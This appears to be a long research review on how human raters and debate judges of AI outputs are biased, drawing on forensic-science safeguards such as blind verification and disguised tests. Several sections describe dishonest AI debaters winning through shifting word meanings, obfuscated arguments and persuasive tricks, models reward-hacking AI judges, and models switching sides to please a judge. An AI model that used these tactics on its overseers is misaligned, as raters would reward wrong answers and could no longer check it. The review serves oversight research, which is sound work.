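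A more serious limit is that the opponent never responded to the manipulation. Liu and colleagues kept the other side's speeches unchanged from the unmanipulated debate. This made the comparison clean, but it meant that when one debater distorted the other's position, the other's reply did not mention the distortion. Proponents of debate rely on opponents to point out such distortions. The experiment shows that presenting the opposing case does not neutralise persuasive wording. Whether an opponent given the chance to expose the wording would succeed remains untested.

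Truth had no measurable advantage even in the debates without manipulation. Only 37 of the 72 people who read them (51%) chose the culprit. With manipulation, 153 of 297 did, also about 51%, because the tricks helped each side equally often. But the stories are puzzles written to mislead, Liu and colleagues chose the most tempting innocent suspect as the rival, and six short speeches left little room to pursue a disputed fact. Four such stories cannot show whether truth has an advantage in debates generally. The study also didn't include a consultancy, so it doesn't show that a judge would do better with one AI than with two.

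Liu and colleagues report that judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They attribute the gap to speaking order. However, the true side, the debater accusing the real culprit, always spoke first in two stories and always second in the other two, so the gap could just as well be due to the second pair of stories being harder.

People who recognised the manipulation were no more accurate. The 88 who correctly named the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other people who read a manipulated debate. But both groups identified the culprit about equally often (52% and 51%), because those who recognised the manipulation discounted the manipulated side whether or not it was telling the truth. People were also poor at noticing manipulation. They reported biased arguing in 55% of the manipulated debates and 49% of the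 others, a d′ of about 0.2. Experience of judging debates gave no clear protection. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, whereas Carro and colleagues found that confident judges were more accurate. The results may differ because a good detective story makes the wrong suspect seem obvious.

Liu and colleagues told their debaters to use the tricks, so the study also leaves open whether models would learn them on their own. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) suggests that they would. In its experiments, an AI replaced the human judge during training. Models trained with debate exploited the judge less than models trained with the usual method, but according to the paper, debaters can still be expected to exploit their judge unless the rules restrict them.

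### Arguing against one's own belief

A debater who defends a false answer may believe it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their views on moral dilemmas and contentious questions, kept the 145 on which each model gave a stable answer, and had the models debate them before an AI judge. All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed.

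However, when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing the debater's view, it rated those that went against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the other side more. If this holds for people, a rater asked which side argued better may choose the side whose debater doesn't believe its case, so it would be safer to ask which answer is right.

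The paper presents its results as support for the assumption that lying convincingly is hard, but this support is weak because the questions had no established right answers and the judge was another AI. Across repeated debates on the same question, that judge favoured the same position about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing. The models may therefore have won when arguing for their own beliefs simply because the judge shared them. Even if models do argue better for what they believe, that would not protect a judge from a model whose belief is wrong.

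### Shifting meanings and hidden flaws

Human debates at OpenAI around 2020 had already shown two ways a dishonest debater could win. AISI describes them as using ambiguous language and making obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are too hard to find.

A debater could use ambiguity to mislead the judge on the Linda puzzle. The debater for answer B first says that "bank teller" suggests a woman with no interest in politics, which makes A sound unlikely. When the opponent replies that feminist bank tellers are bank tellers too, the debater says that it never denied this and moves on to Linda's past. The judge may not notice that the meaning of "bank teller" has changed.

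Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed cross-examination as a remedy. The opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it made the claim, and asks whether "bank teller" includes feminists. The copy has no record of the rest of the debate, so it can't tailor its definition to what the debater needs later. If it answers yes, B cannot be the more probable answer, and if it answers no, the debater has been answering a different question. Human experiments can only approximate this, because a person can't be restored to an earlier state of mind. AISI notes that more recent ones, such as Michael and colleagues', have left out cross-examination.

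Obfuscated arguments are harder to deal with. Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false claim with 100 difficult steps, one of which is wrong, and neither side can tell which. The opponent knows the conclusion is false but has to challenge a particular step, and a random pick has only a 1% chance of being right. A judge who sees the challenge fail will probably think the argument is sound. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers made a similar inference when they treated a fruitless web search as confirmation.

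An earlier protocol avoided the problem by making debaters write out the complete argument in a form that people could check, but this gives up the advantage of zooming in. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, which keeps that advantage by changing what the opponent has to do.

1. The prover makes a claim and divides it into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
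3. The prover picks one probability and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that smaller claim until a person can judge what remains.

In the example, the estimator can give every step a 99% probability of being correct. These estimates are consistent with the whole argument being wrong, because 100 steps that each have a 1% chance of error contain one error on average. The prover doesn't know where the error is either, so it can't point to a clearly unreasonable probability, and the estimator wins without finding the flaw.

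An honest prover whose argument needs all 100 steps to be true may lose when given the same 99% estimates. Each estimate is too low by only one percentage point, which is very hard to demonstrate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee victory for an honest prover only if it can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. A program with many overlapping tests could provide one, because no single test has to be decisive. If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects even a true claim, to avoid accepting false ones. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

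The protocol has had little practical testing. AISI listed a trial with human participants as future work. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports that very small models trained on the protocol did not learn to argue honestly.

| What misleads the judge | Remedy | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw that the judge would overlook | An opponent who points it out | The judge has to recognise a good objection |
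| A word that changes meaning | Cross-examination of a saved copy | The judge has to see why the two meanings matter |
| A flaw that neither side can locate | Prover-estimator debate | Some honest arguments lose |
| Length, jargon or a prior belief | None of these | The judge can still choose the wrong side |

The mathematical guarantees do not cover the last row. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that formal analyses of debate treat the human's judgments as defining what is correct. They prove that a few human judgments can settle a huge question, assuming those judgments are right. Narrowing the dispute makes this assumption more plausible, since most people can check a version number. But it also makes the verdict depend entirely on one small question, which the debaters help to choose. A dishonest debater would benefit from steering towards a question like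 Linda's, which is short and easy to understand but which most people answer wrongly.

### What a debate judge can do without

A fingerprint laboratory can withhold a confession from an examiner, who doesn't need it, but a debate judge needs the arguments, which are also the means of persuasion. Other information can still be withheld. Michael and colleagues hid the participants' identities. They also held back each debater's speech until both were ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay could have given them away. The delay would have made judges more accurate only in the experiment, because a trained model can't be counted on to take longer to write when it lies.

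Speaking order may also bias the judge. In Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the AI judge favoured whoever spoke second when the debaters took turns. If both debaters write at the same time, neither gets the last word, and the organiser can shuffle the order of their speeches, as in an anonymous comparison.

Limits on the arguments themselves need more care. A cap on length removes most of the advantage of verbosity, but it can also cut off an honest debater who needs space to explain. An editor could replace jargon with plain words, as in a masked format described in a later section. But to remove a fallacy, the editor would first have to decide that it is one, which is the judge's job. Verified quotations seem the most useful restriction, because they help the judge see which of a debater's claims have evidence behind them.

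Developers can also withhold information about the judge from the debaters, which forensic laboratories never had to consider. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the debaters could see the judge's current probabilities, so they could tell which arguments were working. In 2025, Carro and colleagues found that when they described a judge whose views conflicted with a model's own, the model often switched sides to suit the judge. That is a good reason to hide judges' beliefs from the debaters, as they did in 2026. Even when one judge's opinions are hidden, though, debaters still learn what most judges have in common from the rewards they receive in training.

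In Michael and colleagues' debates, a third of the wrong verdicts came from judges who stopped after a single round or right after changing their minds, before the debaters could respond to their latest reasoning. To reduce such mistakes, a developer could require another round whenever the judge switches sides.

### Experts for each side in court

Courts have long put technical disputes before people who can't resolve them alone, and in many trials the jury hears from experts hired by each side. The Mayfield case illustrates why an opposing expert might help. The court's independent expert agreed with the FBI, but an expert whose job was to attack the match could have pointed out that the tiny dots that impressed the unit chief were missing from another print of the same finger. A juror can check whether dots are missing, but would find it harder to decide whether a blurred spot is the end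 of a ridge. If two experts argued about that spot, the one who sounded more authoritative would probably win.

Hired experts can also make a lopsided question look balanced. If nine out of ten experts would reject a forensic match, the prosecution can look for the tenth, and the jury still sees one expert on each side. Debate has the same effect whenever the organiser assigns each debater an answer, because the wrong answer gets as able an advocate as the right one. The judge should therefore not treat an answer as more likely to be right just because there is a good argument for it.

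Legal methods for improving judgment apply only partly to debates. Liu and colleagues cite work by Chris Guthrie and others showing that trained judges also rely on intuition, and they report that checklists have made different judges' decisions more alike, which reduces noise but not necessarily bias. They suggest asking debate judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies separately before deciding, but nobody has yet tested this on their debates. In their data, people who said they had relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. However, nearly all the people who said they had relied on physical evidence had read one of the two easier stories, and they sided with the manipulated debater as often as anyone else.

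Dror lists experts' tendency to favor the side that pays them as a source of bias. A court could reduce this bias by having experts record their analysis before they learn who is paying. This safeguard can't work for an AI debater, which has to know its side to argue. Everything it says is advocacy, so the judge can rely only on the parts that someone can check.

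## Second reviewers, AI critics and corrections after the rating

On 18 April 2024, a circuit court in Multnomah County, Oregon, barred prosecutors from presenting evidence that a second examiner had verified a firearms match. Firearms examiners compare the marks that guns leave on bullets and cartridge cases, and a colleague often checks their conclusions. In this case, the colleague knew the first examiner's conclusion before starting the check. Dror quotes the court as finding "reasons to question the value of the verifier's conclusion".

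The objection applies even if the match was right, as it does when an examiner has heard about a confession, because jurors would count the same evidence partly twice. Likewise, a developer would count the first rating partly twice if a reviewer saw it before confirming it.

A year later, the Oregon Court of Appeals cast doubt on firearms matching itself in *State v. Adams* (2025). Two state analysts had matched ten cartridge cases from a Portland shooting to a pistol. According to Trellis' *Oregon Court Ruling Questions Reliability of Gun Casing Forensics*, the court found that the analysts had relied on subjective judgment and lacked objective criteria. Without such criteria, agreement between examiners is one of the few signs that they are right, so it matters a great deal whether they reached it independently.

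### What blind verification catches

In blind verification, the second examiner does not know the first one's result. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, know of only one study that tested its effect on firearms examiners. The odds of disagreement were five times as high when the second examiner was blind. If informed verifiers disagreed in 2% of cases, blind ones would disagree in about 9%. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had the higher professional status. But the study used real cases in which the correct answers were unknown, so it doesn't show how many of the extra disagreements exposed a mistake.

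In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, examiners compared pairs of fingerprints for which the correct answers were known, and wrongly ruled out 8.8% of the matching pairs. The study estimates that an independent second examiner would repeat 19% of those mistakes and disagree with the rest. When the original examiners saw the same pairs again months later, they repeated about 30% of their mistakes, so a second examiner catches more of them than the original examiner does by looking again.

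Part of the benefit arose because a few examiners made a disproportionate share of the mistakes, so a colleague chosen at random was usually more careful. Blind verification should therefore work well against mistakes particular to one rater. It will do much less for the Linda puzzle, because a randomly chosen reviewer would probably pick "feminist bank teller" too.

### Tests disguised as ordinary work

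Examiners and raters may be more careful when they know they are being tested. A blind proficiency test avoids this by slipping an item with a known answer into routine work. In 1977, a national study sent American laboratories both declared and disguised tests, and the laboratories made more false matches and more missed matches on the disguised ones.

In 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center began testing its analysts with mock cases disguised as real ones. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality division invents suspects, prepares the evidence and submits it through the police property room. By 2018, the target for these tests was 5% of each section's monthly caseload. Analysts spotted some early tests because the handwriting on the forms was too neat, so staff began writing messily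 or with the wrong hand. An analyst who correctly identifies a test receives a Starbucks gift card, and one who guesses wrong pays a dollar.

By the end of 2018, the laboratory had completed 901 items under the programme, all satisfactorily, and analysts had recognised 51 of them as tests. These items included 40 blind verifications of firearms cases. In eight of those, the two examiners reached different conclusions and then discussed the evidence until they agreed. Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff. The Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board Packet 01.9.26* (2026) lists disguised tests and blind verifications throughout 2025.

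A laboratory's perfect record depends partly on which results it counts as satisfactory. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 cases with no false matches or false exclusions. However, examiners answered "inconclusive" on 225 (43%) of the 529 comparisons that had a definite answer. (The published figure of 40.3% also counts 29 unsuitable items in the total.) They gave this answer for 31% of true matches and 74% of true non-matches, and the laboratory counted these results as satisfactory because some of the evidence was deliberately poor.

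The 143 non-matches are also too few to show much about very rare errors. Examiners with a true false-match rate of 2% would get through that many without a mistake roughly one time in 20. Because two examiners had agreed on every conclusion, the results measure the laboratory's procedure rather than any one person's skill.

Developers can disguise a test more easily than Houston can, because a planted answer has no handwriting or packaging. Choosing which mistakes to plant is harder, because training changes the mistakes a model makes, and a rater who catches errors from last year's model may miss those of the current one. It would help to record how difficult each planted item is, much as CSAFE (2025) researchers measured the quality of 376 fingerprints from Houston's tests to see whether quality affected examiners' conclusions.

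Planted mistakes may also keep raters alert. AISI notes that people who audit an AI's work will mostly see acceptable material, which makes it hard to keep looking for rare failures. Dror calls this the prevalence effect, in which people are more likely to miss things that are rare. Planting more mistakes makes them less rare, but it could simply make raters stricter, so a developer also has to plant correct answers and track how many of them the raters reject.

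### How one mistake gathers support

In 2021, an examiner at the Rhode Island State Crime Laboratory wrongly concluded that a particular Glock pistol had fired 13 cartridge cases, and a colleague verified the match. The examiner was later unable to testify, so in 2024 the colleague re-examined the evidence and again declared a match, which a third examiner verified.

Nichols (2024), in *Report of Findings*, reviewed the case for the laboratory and found marks so different that they should have ruled the pistol out at once. A national database had pointed to the right Glock in 2022, but Nichols thought it understandable if the investigator did not follow up that lead, since the laboratory had already confirmed the other pistol.

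The laboratory's policy was to verify such matches blind. But its worksheet apparently had space for both examiners' results, and the first examiner had innocently mentioned to the third that the case was an identification. Nichols attributes the error to careless comparison, confirmation bias or both, and the evidence can't show which.

Dror names two ways a bias can spread like this. In a bias cascade, the same biasing information reaches several people who should work independently, as when an investigator tells both a fingerprint examiner and a pathologist about a suspect's criminal record. In a bias snowball, each person's biased conclusion helps to bias the next person. For example, an eyewitness identification influences a DNA result, and a fingerprint examiner who knows about both is under pressure from both.

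The same thing can happen to a rating. Suppose the screen for the Linda puzzle shows a note that answer B comes from a newer model. A rater chooses B, an AI critic comments on the two answers, and a reviewer makes the final decision.

| Stage | What can bias it in a cascade | What can bias it in a snowball |
|---|---|---|
| First rater | The note | The note |
| AI critic | The note | The note and the rater's choice of B |
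| Reviewer | The note | The note, the choice of B and a critique defending B |

In the cascade, removing the note solves the problem. In the snowball, the developer also has to hide the first rater's choice from the critic, and hide both the choice and the critique from the reviewer until the reviewer has recorded an opinion. With either fix, everyone still has to read the persuasive paragraph about Linda's activism in answer B.

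A snowball also makes the final rating look better supported than it is. If three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, a unanimous verdict is right 93% of the time. If the second and third merely copy the first, the unanimous verdict is right only 70% of the time. A developer who sees three matching votes can't tell which case applies without knowing what each judge saw.

Dror adds that people who receive a conclusion can influence the person who reached it, for example when prosecutors press an examiner to reconsider a report. The same thing happens in a rating pipeline if a manager returns every rating that conflicts with the AI critic and asks the rater to look again. Agreement with the critic will rise whether or not the critic is right, and the raters will learn which ratings get returned.

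### What an AI critic can add

An AI critic points out possible mistakes in an answer for a rater to check. AISI lists how best to use such help among its open questions, and asks whether raters tend to ignore an assistant or follow it uncritically. How much raters should rely on the assistant depends on how accurate it is.

Horter and colleagues measured how well AI judges tell a correct answer from one that shows a known cognitive bias. ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking gave the biased answer the higher bias score in 98% of pairs from a set of 205 questions about eight biases. On a much larger set covering 29 biases, the small model Mistral-7B-Instruct did so in 82% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

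The smaller judge's results varied widely around its average from bias to bias. On five of the 29 biases, it was not reliably better than chance. On some, its raw verdicts were consistently backwards, so Horter and colleagues checked it against 20 labelled examples of each bias and reversed its verdicts where necessary. Without labelled examples, a developer could not have told those biases from the ones the judge handled well.

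In these tests, the judge knew that one of the two answers was more biased. In ordinary work, a critic will mostly read acceptable answers and will sometimes object to them. Suppose a rater would otherwise accept 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and the critic objects to 80 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones. A rater who follows every objection rejects more right answers than wrong ones, but a rater who ignores the critic accepts all 100 wrong answers.

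Real raters would probably fall between the two. If they followed the critic as often as people adopted contrary AI advice in Berger and colleagues' data (34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong), they would reject 27 of the mistakes and 18 of the good answers. They would rely too little on the sound objections and too much on the unsound ones, and telling them to trust the critic more would fix only the first problem. Help with checking can also fail, as it did when GPT-4 suggested research questions to the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study.

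An AI reviewer is easier to keep unaware of the first rating than a human colleague, because a developer can start it in a fresh context, where it has no memory of the rating and can't hear about it from coworkers. The developer can also have it review the same answer twice, once with the rater's label and once without. Comparing the two reviews would show how much the label sways it.

A fresh context does not change the reviewer's training. Horter and colleagues note that language models pick up human cognitive biases from their training, so a critic may find the paragraph about Linda as convincing as people do. Critics can also favour text like their own, and Ansari and colleagues found this even when the models' names were hidden. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point to Tulu 3, a publicly available model trained on answers written by GPT-4o and on GPT-4o's judgments of which answers were better.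 Tulu 3 could pick up any quirk GPT-4o had learned from its raters, even though those raters never saw the new model. If the critic and the judged model share a mistake, the critic's approval will be weak evidence in the cases where the rater most needs help.

The wording of an AI's warning can also bias the person who reads it. Scurich and Albright describe a national ballistics database that sends examiners possible matches with an instruction that an examiner must "confirm" them, and they find it hard to imagine anything more suggestive. AISI expects people to make the final decision when automated filters flag suspicious behaviour by an AI agent. If those people receive only flagged cases, they will presume guilt in each one. Mixing in unflagged cases, without saying which are which, would remove that presumption but give them more cases to review.

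### Pooling independent ratings

The simplest way to combine several independent ratings of the same answer is to take a majority vote. If eleven raters are each right 70% of the time, the majority will be right 92% of the time. But if they are each right only 40% of the time, as on a misleading question, the majority will be right only 25% of the time. Developers often don't know in advance which questions are misleading.

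A developer can also weight the votes by confidence. For independent raters choosing between two answers, the best weight is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the rater is right. A judgment that is 90% likely to be right gets a weight of 2.2 and one that is 60% likely gets 0.4, so one 90% judgment outweighs five 60% judgments. But p has to be the rater's real accuracy, and stated confidence predicted accuracy poorly in Liu and colleagues' detective debates.

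Albright (2022), in *How to make better forensic decisions*, proposes a way to measure how accurate examiners are at each level of confidence they state. Examiners would have to choose between "match" and "no match", with no inconclusive option, and state their confidence on an eight-point scale. Tests with known answers would show how often each examiner is right at each level. One examiner might be right 90% of the time when "fairly sure" and another 65%, and a court could use these rates to interpret their stated confidence. A developer could calculate the same rates for each rater from planted items with known answers.

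The conversion may fail when the evidence changes. In Albright's model, an examiner calibrated on fresh cartridge cases is less accurate at a given level of confidence when judging weathered ones, unless the examiner adjusts for the added difficulty. People may adjust, since eyewitnesses' confidence predicts their accuracy about equally well in good and bad viewing conditions. But training on approval specifically favours wrong answers that make raters feel sure, whereas weather damages cartridge cases regardless of what examiners think. A conversion measured on an old model could therefore overstate raters' accuracy on a new one, so the developer would need to measure it again after each round of training.

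AISI also asks whether raters should discuss an answer before they rate it, and notes research in which discussion greatly improved groups' accuracy. Discussion can help most when one person knows something the others don't. If most raters miss that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, one rater who explains this could correct the whole group, while a vote would keep the error. Discussion works less well when everyone has read the same material, and Carro and colleagues found that discussion after a debate did not improve accuracy.

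Discussion is riskier when raters haven't yet recorded their own judgments. A senior rater who speaks first can lead the others to adopt the same opinion, as the effect of status on firearms verifiers suggests. Houston's examiners discuss a blind verification only after both have recorded their conclusions, and a third examiner works independently if they can't agree. Keeping the original ratings also lets a developer use planted items to check whether discussion usually moves raters towards the right answer. Reviewing everything this way would be expensive, so a developer could reserve it for cases like those in which linear sequential unmasking calls for a second examiner, such as when someone wants to reverse a confident judgment.

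### Giving suspect ratings less weight

When no second opinion is available, a developer can still reduce the influence of ratings that look biased. Horter and colleagues do this by changing β, which represents the rater's consistency in the choice formula. Instead of one β for everyone, each rating gets its own:

β = σ(k(θ − D))

D is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that the rater's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply β falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a rating with a D of 0.28 has a β of about 0.9, and one with a D of 0.72 has a β of about 0.1.

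Because D depends on the chosen answer and not just the question, a rater who correctly picks "bank teller" keeps nearly full weight. A method that discounted every rating of the Linda puzzle would also discount the correct ones, which are especially valuable because they are rare.

A small β weakens a biased rating but does not reverse it. When the reward model scores two answers equally, a rating pushes the chosen answer's score above the other's with a strength of β/2, the slope of the training loss at that point. The table shows the total push from four ratings of the Linda puzzle.

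| Ratings | Push towards B | Push towards A | Favoured answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three for B and one for A, all with β = 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 | B |
| Three for B with β = 0.1, one for A with β = 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.45 | A |
| Four for B with β = 0.1, none for A | 0.20 | 0 | B |

The correction works in the second row because one rater chose A. In the last row no rater did, so the reward model still learns to prefer the wrong answer, only more slowly. Reversing that preference would require a negative weight or a relabelled comparison, and the AI judge would then in effect be doing the rating.

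The table also shows why lowering β for everybody doesn't help. If all four ratings in the first row had a β of 0.1, both pushes would shrink by the same factor and B would still win. Horter and colleagues tried fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, as well as random values, and all did about as badly as the standard value of 1.

They tested the method with the simulated raters described in the first section, where the untrained model scored 42.4%.

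| Biased ratings for each correct one | Correct answers with β = 1 | Correct answers with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The method also raised a second small model's accuracy, from 45.8% before training to 60.0% after. On a general test of truthfulness, the corrected model scored half a point lower than the untrained one, which could be due to chance.

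These improvements are large, but the evenly split ratings in the top row were uninformative, so the rise to 82.7% there must have come from the AI judge and the labelled examples used to set it up. The correction therefore does little for biases that the judge cannot reliably detect. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points on each of the 21 biases that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, and by at most one point on each of the four where it was right less than 55% of the time.

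Horter and colleagues also calculated how the ratings' weights would change if the judge were less accurate. At 57% accuracy, the weights still helped slightly more than they hurt, but the researchers did not train new models to confirm this. It is even less certain that the method works on real ratings, where many raters choose a wrong answer for reasons that don't fit a textbook bias. The researchers also acknowledge a risk of paternalism. Overruling a rater on a question of probability is easy to defend, but an AI that discounts someone's choice between two poems about a goldfish replaces that person's taste with its own.

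### Auditing the raters' state

A judge that is given only the question and the answers can't detect that a rater has spent six hours on distressing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for the bias that such strain may cause, which they call rater state bias. They suspect that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that comfort people immediately, mirror their emotions and put off practical advice.

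A developer with access to the rating records could check whether raters' preferences drift with strain, using the recent share of distressing prompts, session length and the gaps between judgments as rough measures of strain. If preferences stayed stable over time after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions, that would count against the hypothesis. Drift that followed exposure to distressing prompts would support it, though fully separating strain from other changes in the work would take a controlled experiment.

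Outsiders rarely have such records, so the second part of the audit examines a model's answers. It collects at least five answers to each of 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. Software measures features such as how early an answer offers reassurance and how much of it is practical help. Training a model to be warm in general should make its answers warmer on all four kinds of prompt, whereas rater state bias should appear mainly in answers about distress.

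Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet run the audit. Their planned pilot compares three stages in the training of Tulu 3 to test whether the measurements are reliable, but it can't show that raters' strain caused any difference. Developers usually check a reward model by testing whether it predicts human choices held out of its training, but if the same strained raters made those choices, a model that has learned their bias will still score well.

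## A rating procedure built on the forensic rules

Nobody appears to have published a trial of sequential unmasking with people who rate AI output, so a rating procedure built on the forensic rules is still a proposal. The case for it depends on how people making other kinds of judgments have coped with misleading information, and the evidence on that is mixed.

| Case | What misled the judge | Could someone withhold it? | Did committing first help? |
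|---|---|---|---|
| FBI examiner and the Madrid print | The suspect's print | No, only delay it | No, he changed five of his seven original points |
| Examiners re-judging their own matches | A story about the Madrid error | Yes | Not tested |
| Analysts reading a DNA mixture | Possibly a plea bargain | Yes | Not tested |
| Laypeople predicting reoffending | Irrelevant details about the offender | Yes | Not for the final verdict |
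| Readers rating news comments | A label naming a human author | Yes | Not tested |
| Laypeople questioning GPT-3.5 | The model's answer | No, only delay it | Not enough, since 62.5% still accepted its mistake |
| Veterinary radiologists | The AI's findings | No, only delay them | They resisted wrong advice slightly more, but right advice too |
| Raters judging answers after RLHF | The argument or program itself | No, though an argument can come after the answer | Not tested |
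| Judges of detective debates | Length, jargon and fallacies | Partly, by editing | Not tested |

The obvious remedy for misleading information that judges don't need is to remove it. If they do need it, having them commit to an opinion before seeing it has done little to reduce bias, probably because they could still form a new opinion afterwards.

Two experiments with AI advice are more encouraging. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave 160 trainee teachers at a Chinese university 12 classroom problems, each with a recommendation based on a GPT-4 draft. Half of the recommendations contained a deliberate error. The trainees had to choose a teaching plan and a reason for it, and half of them recorded a choice before they saw the recommendation. When the recommendation was misleading, those who chose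 first had 1.9 times the others' odds of getting both the plan and the reason right, and 60% lower odds of copying the recommendation in full. When it was sound, their odds of a right answer were about 18% lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

The radiologists who judged first became more resistant to all advice. Yan's trainees became much more resistant to wrong advice than to right advice, which suggests that they were better at telling the two apart. But it is uncertain how much judging first lowers accuracy when the advice is right, and this loss matters more when most advice is good. Suppose, for illustration, that trainees who saw the advice first got 40% of the problems with misleading advice right and 80% of the others. Yan's results would then mean that judging first raised accuracy by 16 points on the problems with misleading advice and lowered it by about three points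 on the rest. Judging first would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 17% of the advice was wrong.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 Spanish adults to assess defendants' guilt from witness statements. A supposed AI system gave a sound assessment in the first two cases and a wrong one in the third. People judged the third case more accurately if they did so before seeing the AI's assessment, which is a reason to record raters' verdicts early.

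The experiment imitated RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its assessment first and then confirm or change it. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although about two in ten of the prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend. A rating screen that shows an AI critic's verdict above an "agree" button would have the same design.

### What the forensic sources of bias become

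The eight sources of bias that Dror identifies in forensic work all have counterparts in rating, but some match much better than others.

| Forensic source | What a rater meets | Match |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence itself | A fluent, confident answer | Poor, because training shapes the answer to win approval |
| Reference material | The explanation that comes with an answer | Partial, because the explanation is also an argument |
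| Contextual information | The model's name, earlier ratings, a critic's verdict | Close |
| Base rates from past work | Knowing that the model is usually right | Close, though this is often useful to know |
| Organisational factors | Speed targets, or a manager who returns unwelcome ratings | Close |
| Training and education | Guidelines that describe a good answer | Partial, because some guidance defines the task |
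| Personal factors | The rater's politics, tastes and knowledge | Close for questions of fact, poor for questions of taste |
| The way the brain works | The pull of the wrong answer to the Linda puzzle | Close |

The first row describes the most serious problem, because nearly every answer itself contains biasing information, as do the handwritten notes that Dror and colleagues mention.

The right starting point is also less obvious for a rater than for a fingerprint examiner, who starts with the mark from the crime scene. The nearest equivalent is the question, because a rater can use it to work out what a correct answer needs before seeing any answers. The explanation of an answer should come last. Dror similarly advises that jurors hear an audio recording before they read its transcript, because the transcript influences what they hear.

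Dror also observes that bias can affect examiners' judgments more when they have more discretion. Rating an essay involves far more discretion than comparing fingerprints, so any version of the procedure will work best on questions with a definite answer.

Whether the forensic rules fit also depends on why the ratings are collected. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgment, provide independent evidence about facts, or exercise some authority of their own as representatives of the public. Forensic rules suit raters who provide evidence, because evidence can be wrong. But if raters have the authority to decide how a chatbot should discuss a moral question, a developer who sends their confident choices for review is overruling them.

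### A medical question in five steps

Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects every case but also comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. How likely is someone who tests positive to have the disease? The right answer is about 2%, because out of 1,000 people the test flags the one who is ill and about 50 who are not. Answer A is "about 2%", answer B is "about 95%", and a model has written an explanation for each.

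1. *Remove irrelevant details.* Software removes the models' names, earlier ratings and any critic's verdict, and shuffles the answers. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) used similar blinding. Its raters judged work that people had done with AI help, without knowing which model each person had used, how the researchers had described that model or what score an AI judge had given.
2. *Write down what a correct answer needs.* The rater sees only the question and writes that the answer has to allow for how rare the disease is, with a confidence of four out of five. A DNA analyst does much the same by listing the alleles that would include or exclude a suspect. The rater may add requirements later but not delete any.
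3. *Judge the bare answers.* The screen shows "about 2%" and "about 95%". The rater reasons that false alarms must outnumber real cases, and chooses A with a confidence of four. The software locks this verdict.
4. *Judge again with the explanations.* B's explanation argues smoothly that the test is wrong about only 5% of healthy people, so a positive result must be 95% reliable. A's explanation counts the people in a group of 1,000. The rater records a second verdict and, if it differs from the first, identifies the step in the explanation that changed it.
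5. *Send confident reversals to a second rater.* If the rater switches to B, the software gives the comparison to someone else, who repeats steps 2 to 4 without knowing what the first rater decided.

If the second rater settles on A, the developer can ask a specialist or leave the comparison out of the training data. The second rater should also receive some comparisons that nobody reversed, so that they can't infer a reversal from being given a comparison.

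Asking for a reason in step 4 makes some biased reversals visible. Oberlader and Verschuere asked people why they had rated an offender as riskier than the standard scale did. People who had read the irrelevant details early cited them for 56 of the 70 upward departures with a classifiable reason, and people who had read them late did so for 53 of 70. A reviewer could have identified those judgments from the reasons alone. If a rater names a false step in B's explanation as the reason, a reviewer can check that too.

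The models should write their explanations in advance and never see the rater's first verdict. Earlier research found that people follow wrong AI advice less often if they make their own decision before seeing the explanation. But *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) found no such benefit when the explanation addressed the person's own choice and gave reasons why the AI's was better.

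The five steps can show that an explanation changed a rater's mind, but not whether the change was an improvement. In the Linda puzzle, for example, many raters would write in step 2 that the answer has to fit Linda's description, and then confidently choose "feminist bank teller". If the other explanation persuades them that this answer can't be right, the software will flag a correct change of mind as suspicious. If it doesn't, their wrong verdict will never go to a second rater.

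### The same steps in a debate

Liu and colleagues' detective debates are a convenient format to adapt. They included facts, accusations and replies, and the replies could not introduce new evidence. The interface made judges spend a minimum time on each speech and unlocked the verdict only at the end. A version with more verdicts could work as follows.

1. The judge reads the question and the two possible answers, and writes down what evidence would decide between them. The judge does not know which answer the model gave when asked directly. Recchia and colleagues describe the ideal judge as someone who starts out neutral and doesn't know which side the model favours.
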